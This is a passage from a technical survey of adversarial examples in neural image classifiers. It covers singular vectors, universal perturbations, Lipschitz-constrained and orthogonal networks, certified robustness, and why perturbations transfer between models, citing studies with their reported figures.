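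More demanding goals also require more than one singular vector. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) built perturbations that force up to 30 chosen classes to the top of the ranking in a given order. They combined right singular vectors of a Jacobian J restricted to those classes, and outperformed the previous best method on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. But any gradient Jᵀg is a combination of the right singular vectors of J, so the result doesn't show that those with the largest singular values matter most.

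Whether attacks follow the dominant singular vectors may depend on the spectrum. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 100 attacks on each of two networks with the first 20 singular directions of a weight matrix. The results supported the paper's hypothesis that attacks exploit the dominant directions in a compressible network, where a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

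### One direction for many images

The top singular vector of the Jacobian could differ for every image. Universal perturbations test whether networks have sensitive directions that many images share.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed the Jacobian of a hidden layer at 64 photographs and stacked the 64 matrices. The top singular vector of the stack is the single perturbation that changes the layer's activations most across all 64 images. They measured the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm and the change in activations in the ℓ10 norm, the tenth root of the sum of tenth powers, which is close to the size of the largest entry. They then added the perturbation to 50,000 other photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes.

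| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the highest fooling rate. In ResNet50, the four layers listed had singular values from 16 to 139 and fooling rates from 34% to 44%. The layer with the largest value had the lowest rate, and the first convolution, with a value of 60, reached 44%.

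Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the largest singular value could still be used to compare the robustness of networks. Across all layers, they found that the values were generally largest in VGG-19, smaller in VGG-16 and smallest in ResNet50, and the best fooling rates followed the same order. The evidence is thin, because it covers only three networks, and VGG-16 has the larger values in the four layers above. Hidden-layer values also depend on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting any label. ResNet50's values are often a tenth of VGG's or less, yet its best fooling rate is only about a quarter lower than VGG-19's.

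Khrulkov and Oseledets computed a perturbation from only 16 images that fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the test photographs, which cover 1,000 classes. Perturbations computed from layers close to the input generally worked best, and many of them looked like repeating edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets propose that these patterns disrupt edge detection in the early layers. If separately trained networks learn similar edge detectors, that could also help explain why the perturbations transfer between networks.

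### Why convolutional networks respond to waves

Convolution may create shared directions. Without ReLUs, a stack of stride-1 convolutions with wrap-around edges never mixes waves of different frequencies, so the right singular vectors of the whole stack are single Fourier waves, each with some mix of colour channels. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) proved this in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. The result also holds with batch normalisation, which acts as a fixed rescaling once training ends, and with connections that add a layer's input to its output. With a larger stride, a singular vector can combine a few frequencies.

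This partly answers the problem of misaligned layers. Two convolutions may stretch different combinations of channels, but a wave keeps its frequency as it passes through the first. If both layers amplify that frequency strongly, their gains can compound. ReLUs and max-pooling mix frequencies, so for real networks the result is only a hypothesis.

Tsuzuku and Sato added waves to images, one frequency at a time, and counted how many of each network's predicted labels changed. No pixel could change by more than 10 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Across four architectures, the most effective frequency for each network changed 51% to 82% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 96% on CIFAR-100. Random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit changed 5% to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 13% to 26% on CIFAR-100.

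On ImageNet, waves of the same frequency worked on all four networks tested, changing 35% to 50% of labels with a limit of 10 steps, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. Universal perturbations that other researchers had optimised on training images changed 46% to 65%. The waves were much less effective on handwritten digits, where they changed fewer than 1% of labels on three of the four networks.

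Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect in any network. On CIFAR-10, comparing this change with the wave is roughly fair, since a wave that peaks at 10 steps has an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 and the pixel change has a norm of at most 1.7. The comparison is less fair on ImageNet, where the wave has a far larger norm.

Fully connected networks trained on the same small images mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies. This suggests that convolution contributes to the effect, although these networks also had only two hidden layers. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method were concentrated at each convolutional network's sensitive frequencies, so attacks on single images exploit them too. On ImageNet, the sensitive frequencies were in the middle range, contrary to the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise.

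Tsuzuku and Sato chose frequencies by fooling rate, so their experiments don't directly test the role of the largest singular value. A stronger test would be to predict the most effective frequency from the network's Jacobian and then check the prediction.

### Singular vectors without images

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, came closer to predicting universal perturbations from the weights. Using no photographs or labels, they searched for one perturbation that, as it passes through the network, stays aligned with the top right singular vector of each linear layer. No perturbation can match every layer perfectly, so they maximised the total alignment. The table shows the fooling rates on ImageNet, with a limit of 10 brightness steps, alongside those of the best method that uses training images.

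| Network | From singular vectors | Best method with training images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 92.1% |
| ResNet152 | 65.5% | 94.0% |

For AlexNet and the VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers, the top singular vectors yield perturbations nearly as effective as the best known. For GoogLeNet and ResNet152, in which signals take parallel paths or skip layers, such perturbations are about 30 percentage points less effective than the best known. The singular vectors of individual layers may describe these networks less well because no single weight matrix captures the paths' combined effect.

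High fooling rates don't prove that an attack works because of the singular vectors. A rival data-free method that uses cosine similarity instead of singular vectors reached 89.5% on VGG-16 and 87.6% on GoogLeNet. Yan and Tian's best results also started from a background with ImageNet's average colours. With a background of uniform noise, the fooling rate fell from 93.4% to 80.4% for VGG-16 and from 65.5% to 48.0% for ResNet152.

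The early layers contained much of the information needed for the attack in some but not all of the networks. When the attack used only the first half of the linear layers, the fooling rate fell by about four percentage points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, 14 for VGG-19 and 26 for VGG-16.

### Directions with the smallest singular values

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attacks can exploit the directions with the smallest singular values instead. The paper studies models that take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues draw an analogy with inverse problems, in which one tries to recover an input from a measurement of it. If the measurement almost erases some component of the input, recovering that component is unstable. Similarly, they argue, an attacker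 can push a model's internal representation of an image into directions that the next weight matrix almost erases, so that later layers lose the content.

One study measured how much of each token's squared length lies along the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values, and tested an attack that increases this share in selected layers. On 100 ImageNet photographs with the prompt "What is shown in the image?", the attack changed all three models' descriptions more than six other attacks did. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered one measure of word overlap with the original description by 31% to 98% more than the strongest of the six, but on Gemma 3 by at most 3% more.

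Two further results support their account. An existing attack with no spectral objective also moved tokens towards the bottom ten singular vectors in some layers of the feed-forward blocks, though not in the attention layers. Their own attack on Qwen2.5-VL did little damage when they changed it to push tokens towards the top singular vectors.

The singular-value counts are less convincing. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 25% of the weight matrices examined in Qwen2.5-VL, 28% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12% in Gemma 3. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues connect Gemma's smaller losses to its lower share of such matrices. But Gemma also has the lowest share of matrices with a largest singular value above 10, at 11% compared with 19% in each of the other models, so the counts fit an explanation based on large singular values equally well. They also attribute Qwen's greater losses to its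 share of tiny singular values, which they describe as the highest, but LLaVA's is higher.

The main findings of the vision-language study need not conflict with those of Roth and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Roth and colleagues compared the perturbation with the Jacobian of almost the whole network, while the vision-language study compared whole tokens, which include the original content, with the weight matrix of a single layer.

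Both can be right, as an example shows. Let W = diag(10, 0.001), and suppose an attack changes a token from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The token now lies along the bottom singular vector, and the output has fallen from (10, 0) to (0, 0.001). But the change in the token is (−1, 1), and nearly all of its effect on the output comes from the −1, which lies along the top singular vector. If the attack had only added 1 to the second entry, the output would have changed by 0.001.

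Normalisation lets a perturbation along the bottom directions weaken the output along the top ones. If the model rescales each token to length 1 before multiplying by W, adding 3 to the second entry turns (1, 0) into about (0.32, 0.95). The first entry of the output then falls from 10 to 3.2. A barely visible change to the image can move a token this far only if the earlier layers amplify the perturbation strongly.

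The weak attack towards the top singular vectors also fits this reading. Arora and colleagues explained noise in trained networks by assuming that the useful signal lies mostly along the top singular vectors. If that is also true here, pushing a token further in those directions may preserve its content, whereas removing its component along them would destroy it. Researchers could settle the question by projecting the change in each token, instead of the whole token, onto the singular vectors of the next layer, and by comparing the image perturbation with the Jacobian of the full model.

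## Training experiments that limit amplification

If large singular values make a network vulnerable, training it to have smaller ones should make it harder to fool. Some researchers penalize large singular values during training, and others build networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen number. Both approaches also change the margins and limit which functions the network can learn, so a gain in robustness can have more than one cause.

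### Penalties on the weight matrices

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep every singular value of each hidden layer close to 1. After each ordinary training step, they apply a second update to the weight matrix:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This update leaves the singular vectors unchanged and changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), moving it toward 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting used for CIFAR-10, one update reduces a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982, but training takes about 78,000 steps. By the end, the singular values were tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread.

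Adding a residual block's input to its output can double a perturbation, so Parseval networks take a weighted average of the two instead. The only constraint on the final layer is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all weights, so the whole network can still have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

The table gives accuracies for a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, and the column headings give the perturbation's length as a share of the image's length.

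| Training | Unaltered | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Parseval training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and it helped most against small and medium perturbations. Against the largest perturbations, it raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, compared with 18 for adversarial training.

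These robust accuracies are probably much too high. The ordinary network classified 67% of images correctly under perturbations of 2.2%, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that 0.2% was enough to fool GoogLeNet on a typical photograph. A one-step attack misses many adversarial examples, and adversarial training with one-step attacks, as used here, often fails to protect against iterative ones. The gains therefore may not survive a stronger attack.

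Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise only the largest singular value, σ₁, of each layer's weight matrix W. They add ½λσ₁² to the loss. The gradient of this penalty with respect to W is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so a training step of size η multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values alone, apart from the changes due to the ordinary loss. Weight decay shrinks all the singular values by the same factor. One round of power iteration per training step is enough to estimate σ₁, because the weights change little between steps and each estimate can start from the last one. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato use the norm of the kernel rearranged as a matrix, which Tsuzuku and colleagues showed can be smaller than the layer's true norm.

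The penalty was meant to improve accuracy on new images. It raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 90.4% with 64 images per training step, and from 85.8% to 88.5% with 4,096. Roth and colleagues ran a test more relevant to robustness and found that a penalty on each layer's norm gave almost no protection.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

A Jacobian penalty limits amplification only at the training images. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), Hoffman and colleagues penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, which is the sum of its squared entries and also the sum of its squared singular values. For a network with ten logits, J has at most ten nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is between 1 and √10 ≈ 3.2 times its spectral norm.

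Yoshida and Miyato considered penalties on the Jacobian J impractical because training has to differentiate J itself. A random estimate of the penalty greatly reduces the computation. If v is a random unit vector with one entry for each of the K logits, K‖Jᵀv‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J on average, and a single backward pass computes Jᵀv. The trainer adds a multiple of this estimate to the loss and updates the weights by gradient descent as usual.

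Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian norm without lowering test accuracy, and made networks more robust to random and adversarial perturbations. But one of their baselines suggests that the norm is hard to interpret on its own. On handwritten digits, ordinary weight decay reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 4.6 and raised accuracy from 98.9% to 99.2%. Cisse and colleagues note, however, that earlier experiments had found that weight decay does not solve the problem of adversarial examples. Smaller weights also produce smaller logits, so much of the sevenfold drop in the norm may have come with smaller margins.

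The best evidence for Jacobian penalties is still the experiment by Roth and colleagues, in which penalizing the spectral norm of the Jacobian made networks as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarial training did.

### The spectrum of hidden activations

The activations of a hidden layer also have a spectrum, which describes how their variance is distributed over different directions. Cisse and colleagues measured it in a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per hidden layer by calculating the share of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variance.

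| Hidden layer | Ordinary | Adversarial | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 56.0% |

In the last two layers, ordinary and adversarial training both compressed the activations into about ten directions, roughly the number of classes, while Parseval training spread them over more than a thousand. The Parseval and adversarially trained networks were about equally robust to one-step attacks. This kind of robustness therefore does not require a broad activation spectrum, and adversarial training can work without changing the spectrum much. It is harder to tell from this comparison whether a broad spectrum helps, because Parseval training also changes the weight matrices' gains.

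### What ReLU networks with a small product bound can't compute

Penalties only discourage amplification, but a small enough product bound can guarantee that no short perturbation changes a label. Huster and colleagues found this hard to achieve. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify digits and penalised its product bound. The penalty first increased the certified distances, within which no perturbation can change the label, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy and eventually stopped increasing the distances. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only a little.

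The spacing of the data doesn't explain this. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in ℓ2 norm. Huster and colleagues prove that if two classes are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c labels every data point correctly under all perturbations shorter than c/2. The function is 1 at each data point of one class and −1 at each point of the other, and it falls to zero at distance c/2. It would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit the data and withstand perturbations of up to about 2.3.

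They attribute part of the underfitting to limits on what a chain of ReLU layers can express. As described earlier, such a network can't compute |x| with a product bound below 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof tracks the sum of the absolute slope changes and the absolute slopes at the two ends. For a straight line of slope 1, this sum is 2. A linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU can't increase it. The sum for a network with product bound k is therefore at most 2k. For |x| the sum is 4, so k must be at least 2.

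Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the ℓ2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That is false for the column (1, 1), where the two norms are √2 and 1. For |x| and one hidden layer, however, a direct argument gives the same limit. Far to the right, only units with positive input weights are on, and far to the left, only those with negative ones. Let the input weights of these two groups have lengths p and q, and their output weights lengths s and t. Slopes of 1 and −1 require ps ≥ 1 and qt ≥ 1, so the product bound is

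√(p² + q²) √(s² + t²) ≥ ps + qt ≥ 2.

### Activations that preserve the gradient

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) replaces the ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its full length as it passes back through the activation, whereas a ReLU zeroes the gradient for inactive units.

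With groups of two, |x| no longer needs a product bound of 2:

1. Multiply x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2) to get x/√2 and −x/√2.
2. Sort the two values, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) to get |x|.

Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is exactly 1.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with bounded weight norms can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 and a single output. The proof works because sorting can compute the maximum and minimum of two functions. Brau and colleagues caution that the theorem uses the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't automatically extend to the ℓ2 norm that most certificates use. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the proof gives no fixed limit on the number of layers, and that replacing ReLUs with GroupSort had little or no effect on accuracy.

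ReLUs can also work if the layer has a residual connection. The layer

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ max(0, Wx + b)

never increases the distance between two inputs. With W = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|, which a plain ReLU chain can't do without a larger bound. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that residual ReLU networks can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. So the limit that Huster and colleagues found comes from the combination of plain ReLU layers and the product bound. It is not a general cost of limiting amplification.

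### Orthogonal layers and certificates

The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Using orthogonal weight matrices removes one cause of looseness in the product bound, because when every layer stretches all directions equally, it no longer matters whether the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up.

Brau and colleagues point out that the Parseval update with β = ½ is a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each round replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four rounds. Parseval training takes much smaller steps towards the same target and only gets close to it.

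Another method, the Cayley transform, gives an orthogonal matrix directly. Luo and colleagues write it as (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹, where B is any matrix with Bᵀ = −B. For example, if B has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), the result is a 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Training can adjust the free entries of B by ordinary gradient descent, and the layer stays orthogonal. For a convolution, the same transform can act on the small matrix at each frequency.

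The certificate then requires only one pass through the network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 in ℓ2 norm reduces this to zero. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a margin of about 0.34. Its certified distance is therefore

0.34 / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.24.

The second network's margin is 30 times smaller than the first's, but its guaranteed distance is more than three times the distance at which the first fails.

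Such guarantees are proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed networks for which a formally verified certifier issues false certificates because the network's own calculations are rounded. Someone who controls the weights can cause this even for ordinary test images. Errors in the certifier itself can also produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a model for which a published certifier reported robustness on 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

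### Current accuracies

Researchers often report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by about two thirds of a brightness step (1/255). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to report the highest figures for Lipschitz-constrained networks.

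| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training images | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images added | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images added | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for the larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An earlier network with Cayley layers reached 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius, so the method has improved considerably. The remaining loss of ordinary accuracy is small on CIFAR-10, where Cisse and colleagues' unconstrained network reached 95.6%, but much larger on ImageNet, where even Inception v3, an older classifier, reached 76.7% in tests by Liao and colleagues.

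Hu and colleagues keep the weight matrices orthogonal by changing how training updates them. Each step multiplies W by the exponential of a small matrix B with Bᵀ = −B, and this exponential is always orthogonal. They approximate the exponential with a few terms of its series and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. They also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some feature maps by one position. This follows from their theorem that a convolution from one map to one map, with stride 1 and wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels, although this function caused trouble for plain ReLU chains.

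Comparing these figures with the usual robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks would be misleading, because those are measured with much larger perturbations. Roth and colleagues, for example, used an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10, about 12 times the radius behind these figures. Robust accuracy can also overestimate a network's true robustness, while certified accuracy can underestimate it.

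### Whether accuracy falls because of the constraint or the loss

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't by itself exclude any classifier with a finite constant L, because dividing the logits by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same labels. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) attributes this point to Béthune and colleagues (2022). The loss of accuracy must then come from how training chooses among the permitted classifiers, or from architectures that can't represent some of them.

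The loss has a strong influence on this choice because it depends on the scale of the logits. Many constrained networks use a cross-entropy loss that divides the logits by a number τ, called the temperature. With two classes and a margin M, an image's pull on the margin during training is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(M/τ)).

For an image on the boundary, this equals 0.5. For an image with a margin of 0.34, it is 0.42 at τ = 1 but only 0.001 at τ = 0.05. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already positive, which tends to favour robustness. Training at a low temperature concentrates on images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, which tends to favour accuracy.

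Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that dividing the logits by τ has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the Lipschitz limit by 1/τ. In one of their experiments, a network with a limit of 1 was much less accurate than one with a limit of 32. Changing the limit also changes the relation between the logits and the loss, so this difference alone is not evidence that the tighter limit prevents accurate classification.

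The ImageNet results in the table above support this account. Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture with the same Lipschitz limit of 1 for two different radii, mainly by changing the loss to require larger margins for the larger radius. Accuracy on unaltered images was 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger one. The Lipschitz limit can't explain this difference of 16 percentage points because it was the same in both cases. Hu and colleagues also improved accuracy by changing the architecture, so some of the earlier reduction in accuracy came from layers that were hard to train or could represent too little.

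### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers are harder to constrain because ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention scores, removed layer normalisation and limited the norm of every weight matrix during training. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average that gives a block's output a weight of 1/N in a network with N layers.

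They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. For their bounds, they measure each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and take the largest value over all tokens.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Norm limit of 1 per matrix | 10 | 21.2% |
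| Norm limit of 8 per matrix | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Norm limit of 16 per matrix | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last network also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. Its bound is so large because the weighted average prevents compounding only if each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With two matrices of norm 16, a feed-forward block can have a constant of about 227. Even with a weight of 1/12, such a block can multiply the network's bound by about 20. Attention adds further factors that grow with the size of the activations.

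A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too loose to be a useful estimate of the network's actual sensitivity. On one large batch of text, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. These experiments measure how much a small bound reduces performance, and don't test whether the transformers resist attacks. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer's robustness at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

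### Separating gain from margins and capacity

To test cause more directly, Newhouse and colleagues trained two fully connected networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their product bounds, converted to the ordinary ℓ2 norm, were about 0.87 and 435. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 images, the network with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger perturbations. It was therefore more robust without being less accurate on unperturbed images, although both networks had low accuracy.

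Rescaling the logits could produce the 500-fold difference in the bounds without changing robustness, so that difference alone does not explain why the constrained network is more robust. Its gain near the images must have fallen by a larger factor than its margins. The two networks were also trained with different algorithms, so the constraint may not be the only cause.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the limit on gain stayed at 1 while the training data and network size varied. Adding generated images to the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% for the same network. Doubling the network's size raised it further, to 81.7%. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that more parameters allow a smoother fit, but the extra capacity helped only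 with enough data. Without the generated images, making the networks still larger raised their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but lowered their certified accuracy.

If the gain of a linear classifier is fixed by giving its weight vector w length 1, the score of an image is its distance from the boundary. Training can then increase the distances only by shifting the boundary or turning w. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, a Lipschitz limit of 1 permits both the score x₁ and a rescaled version of x₁ + 10x₂. A loss that rewards large margins favours x₁, whose boundary is about ten times as far from the data.

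The success of Lipschitz-constrained training is also evidence for explanations by direction, because the constraint stops a network from enlarging its margins by scaling up its logits. Training has to find directions along which the classes are further apart. Penalising the layers' norms without controlling the margins does much less to force this, which may be why it achieved so little in the experiments by Roth and colleagues. Training experiments can't fully separate explanations by amplification from explanations by direction. In a nearly linear region, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the gain of the logit difference, so any training method that improves this ratio also moves the boundary.

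## Transfer between models and the role of the data

A network's singular values can't explain why a perturbation made for it also fools other networks. Suppose a second network computes f(Rx), where f is the first network and R is a rotation of the input space, which mixes the pixel values. Only the first weight matrix changes, from W₁ to W₁R, and its singular values stay the same, so both networks have the same product bound. If r changes the label that f gives to Rx, then Rᵀr changes the second network's label at x. For a random rotation in many dimensions, r and Rᵀr are nearly perpendicular. But the second network would be useless on ordinary images, because f wasn't trained on mixed pixel values. Two accurate networks have to fit similar data, which may align their sensitive directions.

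### How often perturbations transfer

Szegedy and colleagues conceded that their layer bounds did not explain transfer, but they measured it in the same paper. They trained six models on handwritten digits, computed the smallest perturbations that made each one misclassify every training image, and gave the altered images to the other five. Perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with 100 units per layer on 20.3% of the images. Perturbations made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network on 6.6%. Perturbations made for a linear classifier were larger, and they fooled the 200-unit network on 27.3% of the images and the 100-unit network on 35.9%. Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square size fooled neither network.

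To test whether transfer depends on shared training images, they split the 60,000 training images in half. Networks A and B learned from the first half and network C from the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. The table gives error rates on test images, first for the smallest perturbations that always fooled the source network (root-mean-square size about 0.06), then for the same perturbations scaled to 0.1.

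| Made for | Tested on | Training images | Error at 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Same half | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks' sensitive directions can be related despite the low rates at 0.06. Suppose two classifiers are nearly linear near an image, with boundaries at the same distance ρ and an angle θ between their gradients. A perturbation of length cρ along the first gradient crosses the second boundary only if c cos θ > 1. At c = 1 the gradients must coincide, but at c = 1.6, about the factor used here, a cosine above 0.62 is enough. Two random directions in 784 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 1/28. The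 gradients of the networks trained on different halves must therefore have been much better aligned than chance would give, although the calculation ignores how the distance to the boundary varies between images.

Sharing training images also made a large difference. The scaled perturbations succeeded almost every time between A and B, which were trained on the same half of the data, but at most half the time between networks trained on different halves. Some of the shared sensitivity therefore came from the particular sample, as we would expect from overfitting, and some came from patterns present in both halves.

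Transfer also depends on the training objective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested transfer between larger networks. Perturbations transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, three convolutional networks of different designs, all trained on labelled images. They transferred poorly between two ResNet-50s when one had learned from labels and the other by contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same unlabelled image. Transfer was also poor to and from networks that had learned to fill in hidden patches or remove noise. All the networks ended in a linear classifier trained on labels. A shared architecture was not enough to make these attacks transfer, although convolution may still favour certain waves, as the experiments on universal perturbations suggest.

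### Useful features that are not robust

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks share sensitive directions because those directions carry real information about the label. It defines a feature as any function g that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify unaltered images, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

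One of their experiments tried to remove such features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-layer activations as x. They gave the new image the same label as x. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations.

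| Training images and method | Unaltered | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched to an adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller length. The control in the last row shows that the matching procedure alone does not make a network robust. The third network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap came from the difference between original and altered images, because the third network was less robust on the original test images than on test images altered by the same procedure.

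The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict this class, and changed the label to match. To a person, almost all the labels in the resulting dataset look wrong. The researchers trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, the second dataset, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs and birds.

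| New label | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original dataset) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

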